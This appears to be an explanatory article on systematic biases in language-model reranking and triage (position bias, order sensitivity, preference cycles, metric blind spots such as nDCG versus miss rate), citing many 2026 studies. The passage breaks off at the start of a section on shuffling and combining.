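# Biases of language models when ranking and triaging retrieved items

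## How language models rank and triage lists

Ranking a list means ordering its items by importance. Search engines have done this automatically for decades. Since 2023, developers have used large language models for part of this work. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can follow a written instruction to sort a list. The items come from databases and include web pages, court documents, patients' messages, security alerts, and possible military targets. Researchers call it *reranking* when a model reorders items that a search has already retrieved. *Triage* is ordering or sorting items so that limited attention goes first to the most urgent, while some others are delayed or closed without anyone looking at them.

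A model can rank items in the wrong order because it misjudges one of them or because of systematic biases. Four such biases arise through the same mechanism. The order can depend on the items' positions in the input, their wording, the user's existing beliefs, and scores that look like probabilities but do not behave like them.

### Retrieve, rerank, cut

A typical system has three steps. First, a search that takes little compute picks candidates from the whole database. Most experiments use BM25, an old formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, with more weight for rare words, and keep the 100 highest-scoring documents. The language model then reorders those 100. Finally, a *cut-off* sets the rank or score below which nobody acts on an item, or nobody looks at it.

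The search comes first because running a language model over millions of records for every query would cost too much. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) acknowledges that this limits the whole system, because the model can only sort what the search found.

The cut-off in a ranked list serves different purposes. *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026) lists a threshold that admits documents to a review queue, and a second language model that writes an answer from the few highest-scoring documents. *ListK* (2026) covers database queries in which a language model sorts the records and the database returns only the first K.

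Where a ranked list is cut off can affect the quality of the results more than which model ranked it. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) varied only the rule for cutting off rankings from a commercial model called Jev. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the kept set holds most of the relevant documents and little else. Keeping the first ten documents gave an F1 of 0.506. A score threshold chosen on an earlier year's queries gave 0.630, and the best possible cutoff for each query would have given 0.778. Replacing the weakest of their seven models with the strongest, while still keeping ten documents, raised F1 only from 0.439 to 0.506.

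### Four ways to put the question

In *pointwise* ranking, the model scores each item separately. Each prompt contains the query and one document, and ordinary software sorts the scores. In *pairwise* ranking, the prompt contains two items and the model picks which should come first. In *setwise* ranking, the prompt contains several items and the model picks only the best one. In *listwise* ranking, the model returns the whole order at once.

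| Format | One prompt holds | The model returns | Model calls for 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | one item | a score | 100 |
| Pairwise | two items | the better item | 9,900 for every pair in both orders |
| Setwise | three or more items | the best item | about 123 for a top ten, with sets of three |
| Listwise | typically 20 items | a complete order | about 10, with overlapping windows |

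*Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (Qin, Jagerman and colleagues, 2023) asks a model about every pair of documents twice, swapping the two documents in case their order affects the answer. A document earns one point for each rival it beats in both orders and half a point for each rival where the two answers conflict. A sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons, but it assumes that they are consistent. If a model ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, the final order depends on which comparisons the algorithm makes, and therefore on the order of the input.

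The setwise figure comes from *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine open models. The paper's own variant puts all remaining candidates into every prompt and asks for both the best and the worst, so it fills the list from both ends and ranks all 100 candidates in 50 calls. It made fewer calls than the method using sets of three, but its longer prompts used about 255,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per query against 69,000, and it took 42 seconds against 24. However, it produced a complete ranking, while the sets of three produced only a top ten.

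A listwise prompt often cannot fit 100 documents, or the model ranks that many badly. The usual remedy is a sliding window that moves from the bottom of the list to the top. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* illustrates this with eight passages, a window of four and a step of two. The model first orders places 5 to 8, then places 3 to 6, which now include the top two passages from the first window, and finally places 1 to 4. Only two passages can leave the bottom window, so if three critical items start in the last four places, one of them finishes seventh or lower however well the model judges them. With the common setting of a window of 20 and a step of 10, at most ten of the last twenty items can leave the bottom window in one pass.

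No prompting format performs best in every study. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2025), using open models such as Flan-T5, Vicuna and Llama, found that setwise prompting outperformed the other three formats. *RankSteer* (2026) found a different order for Llama-3.1-8B, with listwise prompting averaging 0.483 on nDCG@10, ahead of pairwise (0.470) and setwise (0.461). nDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first ten results.

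Putting items in the same prompt lets the model compare them, as *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) notes, but it also gives each item a position and neighbours. In *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026) tested the same models with one passage per prompt and with all 100 passages in one prompt. Kev-8B's score fell from 0.517 to 0.387 with the shared prompt, while Kev-27B's went from 0.590 to 0.601. Sharing a prompt therefore seems to hurt small models, at least for relevance. The benefit depends on the task. Frohmann and colleagues found that a shared prompt added 0.043 when the answer to a question was spread over several documents, and nothing measurable when each passage could stand alone.

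### From a model's output to an order

The simplest way to get a ranking from a model is to have it write one. With RankGPT, a prompt from 2023, the model receives numbered passages and writes a line such as 2 > 3 > 1. Written rankings can be defective. Over 97 queries, GPT-3.5 left out passages 153 times, repeated one 14 times and refused to rank 7 times, while GPT-4 left out one passage and refused 11 times. RankGPT's software adds omitted passages to the end in their original order. This is reasonable for web search, but in triage it means an item can rank low because of a formatting error. Such defects have become rarer but have not disappeared. Li and colleagues allowed three retries and still had to fall back on the BM25 order for about one query in fifteen.

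The alternative is to use the model's internal probabilities. Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. A pointwise system can prompt the model to judge whether a passage answers the query and use the probability of "yes" as the score. With graded answers, the score is the expected grade. If the probabilities of grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the expected grade is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. For listwise systems, a method called First sorts passages by the score the model assigns to each passage's number as the first token of its answer. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this method. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) calls using the model's written answer "generation" and using its probabilities "likelihood".

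The same model can rank documents very differently depending on whether the ranking uses the labels it writes or the probabilities behind them. Zhuang and colleagues had FLAN-UL2, an open model from 2023, write a relevance label for 5,000 query-document pairs about COVID-19. It wrote the lowest label for 4,793 of them, so nearly all the documents tied. The probabilities still separated the documents. Across eight collections, ranking by probabilities gave an average nDCG@10 of 0.47 to 0.48, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 for ranking by written labels with ties in random order. Newer models also produce ties. In tests by Frohmann and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (March 2026) gave both candidates the same score in nearly half of all pairs. The tie-breaking rule then determines much of the ranking, and a common rule is to keep the incoming order.

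### The rerankers of 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 with the RankGPT prompt scored higher than purpose-trained systems on nearly every standard test, at about 60 cents and 32 seconds per query. Since then, scores on those tests have changed little, but the price has fallen sharply. GPT-4 scored 0.756 on the 2019 edition of TREC Deep Learning, a set of 43 web-search questions with human relevance grades. In the October 2026 comparison by Dinzinger and colleagues, Jev scored 0.730 on the same questions and cost about $1.11 per thousand queries, roughly 1/500 of GPT-4's price.

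Several kinds of reranker are now in use. Qwen3-Reranker and Prism are open models with extra training on relevant and irrelevant passages, and they score one passage at a time by the probability of "yes". Jina-reranker-v3 scores up to 100 passages in one prompt. Some listwise systems write out their reasoning before they rank. Others write no answer and read relevance from the model's attention, the internal weights that link one part of the text to another, and *Re$^3$Rank* counts these among the best. The newest kind is the decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. TypeSafe AI released the first, Jev, on 15 September 2026, and Cloudflare's Clef and Perplexity's pplx-decider followed with open weights.

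Studies disagree less than their titles suggest about whether decision models rank better than ordinary rerankers. Zhuang and colleagues found that Jev and pplx-decider outperformed three older rerankers. Dinzinger and colleagues held the underlying model constant and found that ordinary reranker training scored 5 to 29 points higher out of 100 on models up to 9 billion parameters, and the same at 27 billion. Both findings can be true if much of the advantage Zhuang and colleagues found comes from a better underlying model.

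In their data, reranker training raised the average score from 0.266 to 0.561 at 0.6 billion parameters, but only from 0.564 to 0.596 at 27 billion. A small model without ranking training is therefore a poor stand-in for a large one, which matters when reading bias experiments because many studies of ranking bias used small models. None of these 2026 comparisons includes a general-purpose closed model newer than GPT-5.4.

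### Relevance is not urgency

Nearly all of this work measures *relevance*, or whether an item answers the query. Triage depends on *urgency*, which is about what happens if the item waits. The two can differ completely. If a clinic searches its inbox for "chest pain", a request for a copy of last year's chest-pain report matches perfectly but can wait a week. A message about a tight jaw and sweating since breakfast may not match at all, even though these can be symptoms of a heart attack.

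*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller et al., 2026) introduces PMR-Bench, one of the few tests of how well models judge urgency. It contains 1,569 messages from a Reddit forum, a US hospital and expert writers. For the forum and hospital messages, a language model sorted the clinicians' replies into six levels, from "needs emergency attention" to "needs no medical attention", and each message was given the level of its reply. Clinicians compared the expert-written messages directly. The models being tested then had to pick the more urgent of two messages, so guessing would be right half the time.

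On the hospital messages, MedGemma-27B, an open medical model, chose correctly in 80% of pairs at least four levels apart and 60% of pairs less than two levels apart. Training on the task raised these figures to 92% and 72%. Only open models were tested, because the hospital data could not leave a secure machine. The labels also depend on how accurately a model read doctors' replies. Still, the trained model got about one in twelve of the pairs at least four levels apart wrong, which makes it much less reliable than a reader would expect from relevance scores.

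The inbox is a mild case of triage because clinicians eventually read every message, typically within two or three business days, so a low rank only causes delay. Gatto and colleagues point out that a message of low urgency may sink to the bottom again each time new ones arrive, and they suggest factoring waiting time into the order. Where staff or software close everything below a cut-off, nobody reads the low-ranked items later, so the system also loses the feedback that would reveal its errors.

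### What nDCG rewards

The standard measure of ranking quality comes from web search, where a user looks at a few results and leaves. Its full name is normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each item has a gain $g$, its importance grade, and the measure divides that gain by a discount that grows with rank:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

An item of gain 1 adds 1 to the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) at the first rank, 0.631 at the second, 0.5 at the third and 0.431 at the fourth. Dividing the DCG of the first ten ranks by that of the ideal order gives nDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

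If a list of ten items has three critical ones (gain 1) and seven others (gain 0), the ideal order has a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 = 2.131. If the third critical item slips to fourth place, staff who can open only the top three will miss it, but the DCG is still 2.062, or about 0.967 of the ideal.

| Ranks of the three critical items | nDCG@10 | Critical items that staff never open |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | none |
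| 1, 2, 4 | 0.967 | one of three |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.901 | one of three |

An nDCG of 0.967 looks excellent, even though a third of the critical items have gone unseen. The loss is even harder to see in an average. If one list in ten has this error and the other nine are perfect, the mean nDCG is 0.997.

The measure can give a higher score to the worse system. If staff open only the first five items, a ranking with the three critical items at positions 3, 4 and 5 misses none of them but scores 0.618, while one with them at 1, 2 and 6 misses one and scores 0.933. For triage, the key measure is the *miss rate*, the share of truly urgent or malicious items that fall below the cut-off or that the system closes.

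Gatto and colleagues recognised part of the problem and subtracted from each list's nDCG the nDCG of the same list in reverse, which penalises urgent items at the very bottom. The three rankings in the table then score 0.575, 0.534 and 0.155. The score falls sharply when the urgent item is in tenth place but only slightly when it is in fourth, though the two failures are equally bad for staff who open three items. A measure that does not include the actual cut-off cannot distinguish these failures from harmless reordering.

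### Random error, bias and the counterfactual test

Averaging over repeated runs or many lists tends to cancel *random errors*, which vary in direction, but not a *bias*, which shifts results in one direction. If a model tends to demote items that appear late in the input, running the same prompt a hundred times will produce the same demotion and make the ranking seem more certain.

Consistency is also separate from correctness. Sorting patients alphabetically gives the same order every time but is useless for triage. A ranker can also be accurate on average yet give different results when its input is reordered. Frohmann and colleagues trained one open model, Qwen3-4B, in five ways, producing scorers whose average nDCG@10 differed by no more than 0.010. They then shuffled the same candidates ten times and recorded which documents passed a fixed score threshold. The average overlap between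 the sets kept in different shuffles (shared documents divided by all documents in either set) ranged from 0.66 for the least stable scorer to 0.84 for the most stable. For two sets of ten, an overlap of 0.66 means that about two documents in each are missing from the other. GPT-5.4 ranked slightly better than all five scorers, but its overlap of 0.71 was lower than that of the most stable of them. *One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) explains that such instability goes unnoticed because ordinary metrics evaluate only the ranking produced from one input order, not how it would change if the same items were rearranged.

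The common method for finding these faults is the *counterfactual test*. The tester runs the same list twice, changing one feature that should not affect the order, and compares the two rankings. Qiao and colleagues, for example, moved one relevant passage through every position from 1 to 20 in the input and changed nothing else. Other tests reword a record without changing its facts, or change the patient's stated race. The standard is slightly different for a user's opinion. An informed opinion can be real evidence, so the model is at fault only if it moves the ranking more than that evidence justifies. The result is a *flip rate*, the share of pairs, or of decisions at the cut-off, that reverse.

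A flip rate needs a baseline, because some models give different answers to identical input. Zhuang and colleagues sent Jev the same 300 requests three more times and found that its probabilities moved by 0.010 on average. Only flips beyond that baseline can be attributed to the changed feature. The direction of the flips also matters. Suppose that moving critical items from the start of the input to the end changes 23 decisions in 100 lists. If 12 items drop below the cut-off and 11 rise above it, the model is unstable, but if 20 drop and 3 rise, it is biased against items at the end.

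Comparing a model's rankings of the same facts in different positions and wordings can reveal errors without anyone knowing the right order. If two rankings disagree, at least one is wrong. But the test misses consistent errors, so a model that ranks every silent heart attack last, whatever its position or wording, would pass. Finding that error requires cases with known outcomes, as does checking whether a score of 0.9 means a nine in ten chance.

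## Position bias: how the input order changes the ranking

The simplest counterfactual test leaves every record alone and changes only the order in which the prompt lists them. *Position bias* is a systematic effect of an item's place in the input on its place in the output. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, measure it by shuffling a list of $K$ items many times and recording how often an item at input place $p$ finishes in the top $k$:

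$$E_k(p) = \Pr(\text{item finishes in the top } k \mid \text{item stands at input place } p)$$

Shuffling gives every item the same chance of appearing at each input position, so a ranker without position bias has $E_k(p) = k/K$ at every position $p$. With 25 items and a top five, that is 0.2. If items in the first position reach the top five 30% of the time and items in the last position only 12%, the ranker favours the start of the list.

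A flat curve does not prove that the order has no effect. Moving to the front might help one patient's record and hurt another's, so that the average stays at 0.2 while both ranks change. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a multiple-choice test of a Llama model. The flip rate was nearly the same under two prompts (55% and 53%), but a measure of how unevenly the model found correct answers at different positions fell from 5.56 to 0.81. Any change in the output when only the order changes is called *order sensitivity*, which is broader than position bias. Developers can correct a position bias by adding points to the disadvantaged positions, but this does not correct order sensitivity that favors no particular position.

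### Noise and neighbours

Part of a flip rate can be run-to-run noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two models compared the same answers repeatedly at temperature 0, which should remove randomness, but their verdicts still flipped between runs. Swapping the two answers left the flip rates about the same, so position was not the cause.

*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) measured this noise by sending questions to Google's Gemini models six times in one fixed order and then in six different orders. With retrieved medical passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 gave more than one answer to 11% of the questions when the order stayed the same and to 20% when it changed. For Gemini-Flash 3 the figures were 15% and 21%, so noise alone could account for most of its apparent order sensitivity. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) found an order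 effect that noise cannot explain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answers a repeated request identically, yet shuffling the options changed 13.2% of its answers.

An item's score also depends on which other items share the prompt. Frohmann and colleagues separate the two effects by writing the score as a sum:

$$f(x,\pi) = \mu(x) + \delta(x,\pi)$$

Here $x$ is the query with its set of items, $\pi$ is the input order, $\mu$ is the item's average score over all orders, and $\delta$ is the deviation under this particular order. Adding a more alarming record to the list can change $\mu$, while rearranging the same records changes only $\delta$. The paper measures order sensitivity with an index that is 0 when all orders give the same ranking and 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated. For a scorer the team trained from Qwen3-4B without correcting for order, the index was 0.209 after reshuffling and 0.099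 after replacing candidates.

Such figures hold only for the prompt that produced them. The prompt in these tests ends with a form prefilled with a dummy grade for every document. Changing that grade from 0 to 3 raised the untrained model's index from 0.298 to 0.386 and cut its nDCG@10 from 0.369 to 0.201.

### When the input order is evidence

A reranker usually receives its list from a search engine that has already sorted it, so the order carries information, and a model that favors the top makes crude use of it. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing the BM25 order lowered its reranker's score by more than 6 points out of 100 on BEIR, a suite of search tests, and that a random order lowered it by less. The paper argues that this weakness matters less in practice because search engines already put relevant documents near the top.

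Frohmann and colleagues give a clearer example of how using the input order can improve a ranking but make the answers based on it less stable. Breaking GPT-5.4's many ties by the incoming order, instead of by a fixed rule that ignored it, raised nDCG@10 from 0.468 to 0.511. But when a second model answered questions from the top five documents, the share of answers that changed between two shuffles also rose, from 9.4% to 20%.

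The argument for trusting the incoming order is reasonable for web search but much weaker for triage, where an inbox may list messages by arrival time and a security console may list alerts by timestamp. If critical cases are equally likely at every position, any weight the model gives to position is an error. Qiao and colleagues mention two similar cases in search: news feeds that list articles by recency, and systems that merge results from several sources without a common score.

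Position bias is a problem even when the search engine is good, because the reranker is there to correct the search, and the items that most need correction are the relevant ones that the search put near the bottom. If the search score is useful, a developer can add it to the final score with a weight chosen on test data. Relying on the prompt order instead leaves that weight uncontrolled. Huang and colleagues point out that position bias is also a security problem, because anyone who controls the order can steer the answer.

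### Attention and the ends of the prompt

Part of the bias comes from how language models process their input. In each layer, attention gives every token a new internal state, a weighted average of the states of other tokens. Most language models use a *causal mask*, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that this mask favours the start of the input and that this bias builds up over the layers.

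Three tokens with equal attention are enough to see why. In the first layer, the third token takes one third of its new state from each token. In the second layer it again averages over three states, but by now half of the second token's state comes from the first token, and so does a third of its own. The first token's share is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61,$$

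while the second token has 0.28 and the third only 0.11. Real attention is not equal, but the mask pushes in the same direction.

Position encoding and residual connections both counteract the drift toward the start of the prompt. The usual way of encoding positions makes attention fade with distance, which favors text near the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Residual connections slow the drift by carrying each token's state from layer to layer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combined both effects with the drift and obtained broad, often U-shaped profiles, with more influence at both ends than in the middle. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, its formula reduced the mismatch with measured influence by about 85% compared with versions that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed strength.

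If a model makes poor use of a record in the middle of the list, it may rank that record too low or too high. The record may drop because the model misses an alarming symptom, or rise because the model notices the symptom but misses the detail that made it harmless.

Fact-checking tests find a similar U shape. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli et al., 2025) tested five open models on claims paired with a block of evidence, padding the prompts with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The evidence appeared at eleven depths, from the beginning to the end, in prompts of four lengths between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. Comparing depths within prompts of the same length separates the effect of position from that of length. Accuracy was generally higher with the evidence at either end.

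For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of position depended on prompt length. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, the model judged 62% of claims correctly without any evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the evidence was 70% of the way through the prompt, accuracy fell from 83% at 2,048 tokens to 64% at 8,192, so the evidence gave almost no benefit at the longer length. At every length, accuracy was at least 83% with the evidence at the start of the prompt and at least 79% with it at the end.

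Not every model shows the U shape. Qwen3-32B scored between 70% and 84% on the same claims, and its lowest score came with the evidence at the end. Still, when a second model reads a ranked list, a document may fare worse in the middle of a long list than at the bottom.

### Training lists with the answer near the top

Fine-tuning can teach a model to expect relevant items early in the input. Several open rerankers were trained on a set of 40,000 examples from MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions, with GPT-4's rankings as the targets. Qiao and colleagues found that passages near the top of the input lists in this set were far more likely to belong near the top of the output, so a model could do well in training partly by favouring passages that appear early.

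When the team moved the relevant passage through positions 1 to 20, three existing rerankers (First, RankZephyr and ListT5) did worse the later it appeared in the list. RankZephyr showed this bias even though its training had included randomly shuffled lists. The team then shuffled whole lists retrieved by Contriever. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over ten collections, multiplied by 100.

| Reranker | Search order | Shuffled order | Loss |
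|---|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 | 0.3 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 | 1.3 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 | 1.8 |
| DebiasFirst | 52.4 | 52.0 | 0.4 |
| Variant trained without shuffled lists | 50.2 | 40.3 | 9.9 |
| Variant trained on balanced lists, without reweighting | 51.9 | 51.9 | 0.0 |

The losses of the published rerankers look small, partly because a random shuffle still leaves many relevant passages near the front. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, First lost 3.2 points. The variant trained without shuffled lists lost 9.9 points, which suggests that skewed training lists can do much more damage than the architecture alone.

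DebiasFirst is the team's remedy, a 7-billion-parameter model with two changes to its training. The first is balanced lists: the software shuffles the passages of each example, divides them into groups and rotates the groups, so that every passage appears in many different places. The second change reweights the training errors. The team ran First on 30,000 shuffled lists and recorded how often a passage at each input place went to each output rank. This frequency is the *propensity* $\omega$. Training then minimises

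$$L = \sum_{a \succ b} \frac{\ell(s_a, s_b)}{(i_a + i_b)\,\omega_a\,\omega_b},$$

together with the ordinary penalty for writing the wrong ranking. The sum covers every pair in which passage $a$ should rank above passage $b$. The penalty $\ell$ grows when the model's scores $s$ put them the wrong way round, and $i_a + i_b$ gives pairs further down the list less weight. If First rarely moved a passage from place 18 to rank 1, the propensity for that move is small, and dividing by it makes errors on such passages count for more. To judge by the table, the balanced lists did nearly all the work against order sensitivity, while reweighting added half a point in the original order.

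DebiasFirst does worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage is in one of the first three places, and worse than First and ListT5 when it is in one of the first four. A good search engine usually puts relevant passages in those places, yet DebiasFirst still had the best average when the passages were in the search engine's order. Qiao and colleagues tested only windows of 20 passages, and all their training used one model from 2023.

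Balancing the training data does not always remove position bias. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 891,107 examples in which the correct option appeared equally often in every position. The model's answers still depended on the order of the options until the team stopped the options from attending to one another. The architecture can therefore produce position bias without skewed training lists, though such lists make it worse.

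### Code that keeps the input order

An item's input position can also affect its rank through the software around the model. RankGPT adds omitted passages to the end of the ranking in their original order, and a current comparison in *Re$^3$Rank* does something similar. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna each read 50 candidates and returned the ten it judged most useful, and the software then listed the other 40 in search order. If staff using such a system opened the first 20 items, the search would have chosen and ordered the last ten of them.

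Splitting a long list into batches can also make grades inconsistent between batches. Frohmann and colleagues scored 100 documents in five consecutive batches of 20, with grades from 0 to 3. The first batch was full of strong documents and the last was full of weak ones, so a grade of 2 did not mean the same thing in both. Assigning documents to the five batches in turn, one at a time, raised the nDCG@10 of an untrained Qwen3-4B from 0.370 to 0.422, but did not make the set of documents above the threshold any more stable.

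Small models sometimes copy the input order instead of ranking the items. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, asked two recommendation models to pick ten of 30 short videos, with each video represented only by a code. The 1.7-billion-parameter model returned the first ten in their original order for 42% of users, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so for 21%. In one case the larger model stopped after 46 tokens and left out the video the user had responded to, which was near the end of the list. GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5, which read text descriptions of the videos, never copied the input order. A few lines of code can detect this failure by counting how often the output repeats the input order.

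### Unstable preferences between pairs

Exposure by place, the measure at the start, averages over items. To see what happens to particular items, Bito and colleagues propose *Pairwise Preference Instability* (PPI). They divide the input into three regions, the head, middle and tail. Let $q(i,j \mid b_i, b_j)$ be the share of runs in which item $i$ finishes above item $j$ when $i$ stands in region $b_i$ and $j$ in region $b_j$. The instability of the pair is the gap between the most and least favourable arrangement:

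$$\mathrm{PPI}(i,j) = \max_{b_i,b_j} q(i,j \mid b_i,b_j) - \min_{b_i,b_j} q(i,j \mid b_i,b_j)$$

The score for a ranker is the average over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{PPI} = \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{1 \le i < j \le K} \mathrm{PPI}(i,j)$$

Suppose item A ranks above item B in 90% of runs when A is in the head and B is in the tail, in 40% when they swap places, and in between 40% and 90% for every other arrangement. The pair's PPI is then 0.5.

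The experiment used three small open models, lists of 25 films or books, and 20 shuffles per list. The rankings came from the models' internal probabilities, so the same input always gave the same output. The table also gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | PPI, films | PPI, books | Tau, films | Tau, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
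| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.478 | 0.385 | 0.636 | 0.699 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.473 | 0.433 | 0.629 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.541 | 0.450 | 0.580 | 0.619 |

A tau of 0.58 means that about one pair in five changes order between two shuffles. The PPI values are harder to interpret because chance alone can produce a wide gap between the largest and smallest shares. With nine combinations of regions and only 20 shuffles, each share rests on about two runs, and a ranker that guessed at random would have a PPI above 0.9. PPI is therefore more useful for comparing rankers under the same number of shuffles than as a literal measure of how much preferences change.

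Bito and colleagues repeated the film test for Llama with 15 and 50 items, comparing plain reranking with three methods for reducing position bias. The four approaches kept the same order of stability at every list length. One of the methods, STELLA, flattened the exposure curve, treating all positions equally on average. With 25 items, it put a relevant film in the top five in 59% of lists, against 56% for plain reranking. But it also raised PPI from 0.48 to 0.83 and cut tau to 0.12, making the individual rankings almost unrelated to one another.

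The direction of the bias is also hard to predict, so a correction tuned on one model could easily make another worse. The Llama model in this study favoured late places, whereas the rerankers in Qiao and colleagues' test favoured early ones. *BayesJudge* (2026) had models compare two summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on the order, choosing whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 order-dependent verdicts, with 68 for the second place and 38 for the first.

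### Preference cycles

Input order can change a ranking even if the model has no position bias in any single comparison. Suppose the model compares patients two at a time and always ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, whichever patient the prompt lists first. Each patient wins once, and no ranking agrees with all three answers.

Insertion sort, a common sorting method, takes the patients one by one and moves each up past anyone they beat. Starting from A, B, C, it compares B with A (A wins) and then C with B (B wins), so it returns A, B, C. It also returns B, C, A and C, A, B unchanged, so in all three cases the patient listed first is ranked first.

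The usual explanation for such cycles is noise: the model has one underlying order and sometimes departs from it by chance. If that were so, the probabilities would obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time,

$$p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in every possible pair on each of four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and random labels. In nearly all cases, the models' choices were too inconsistent to be explained by noise around a single ordering, and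 they remained significantly inconsistent even within a single wording and order. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings, each consistent in itself, and that different runs draw on different ones. Three equally common orderings are enough to produce a cycle:

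- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A ranks above B in two of the three runs, B above C in two, and C above A in two. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with model runs in place of voters.

In their fitted mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, two orderings, with weights of 29% and 12%, put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, in third place, while the dominant ordering put it in 41st. An average would put Denver somewhere in the middle, where none of the three has it. In most cases, a mixture predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

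The evidence for a mixture of orderings is good but not conclusive. A single ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues concede that errors affecting several comparisons at once could look like a mixture, and that they haven't independently confirmed the orderings, for example by examining the models' internals. If the account holds for triage, one ordering might reflect how ill patients are now and another how fast they could get worse. Averaging many runs would then combine the two criteria, when clinicians should choose between them themselves.

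### Leading models of 2026

Stronger models are less sensitive to order, but no recent audit finds that the problem has gone. In May 2026, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that can read both text and images. The table shows the share of questions on which a model gave more than one answer across six different orders. The last column averages five tests, which reordered answer options, evidence passages, ranked documents, images, and mixtures of text and images.

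| Model | Ranked documents | Answer options | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 8% | 11% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 26% | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 41% | 79% | 62% |

These figures include run-to-run noise, which the team measured only for the Gemini models. ChatGPT 5.5 was the steadiest of the 18 models when the order of the answer options changed, but it changed its answer to a quarter of the questions when the order of the ranked documents changed, so one test cannot replace the other.

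Newer model versions don't always have less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) had models judge pairs of answers in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from 0.5. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.038 for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was at least 0.05 for GPT-5.4 and largest for the small Qwen 3 8B, at 0.192.

The most reassuring result is from the video test by Tang and colleagues, where Gemini-3.6-Flash's top choices were spread evenly over the 30 input positions, as far as we can detect with 400 users. But this is an average across users, so individual rankings may still have depended on the order.

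Longer lists seem to make models more sensitive to order, although the most extreme figures overstate the effect. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as robust only if it was correct in every order they tried. The OpenAI Decisions API's robust accuracy was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. However, they tried as many orders as there were options, so answers had more chances to fail on longer lists. If each reordering had an independent 0.7% chance of spoiling an answer, the same measure would fall from about 98% with four options to about 35% with 151, even if the model were no more sensitive to order.

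Huang and colleagues used a single shuffle at every list length, which is a fairer comparison, and the effect still grew with length. For Qwen3-8B on customers' banking questions, the flip rate rose from 4.7% with two options to 17% with 20. They also had the model score each option alone, to measure its certainty without any effect of order. When the best option's probability on this measure was below 0.8, a shuffle changed more than a third of the answers, compared with 7% when it was at least 0.999. The model's stated probability for its choice from the full list averaged 93% or more in both groups, so it hardly reflected this difference.

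## Ways to remove dependence on order

The simplest remedy, which works with any model, is to rank the list several times, changing the order of the input each time, and combine the results. Developers can also change a model's attention or training so that a single run depends less on the order. These methods aim to make rankings more stable, but a more stable ranking can still be wrong. In triage, stabilising the ranking can even raise the miss rate.

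### Shuffling and combining

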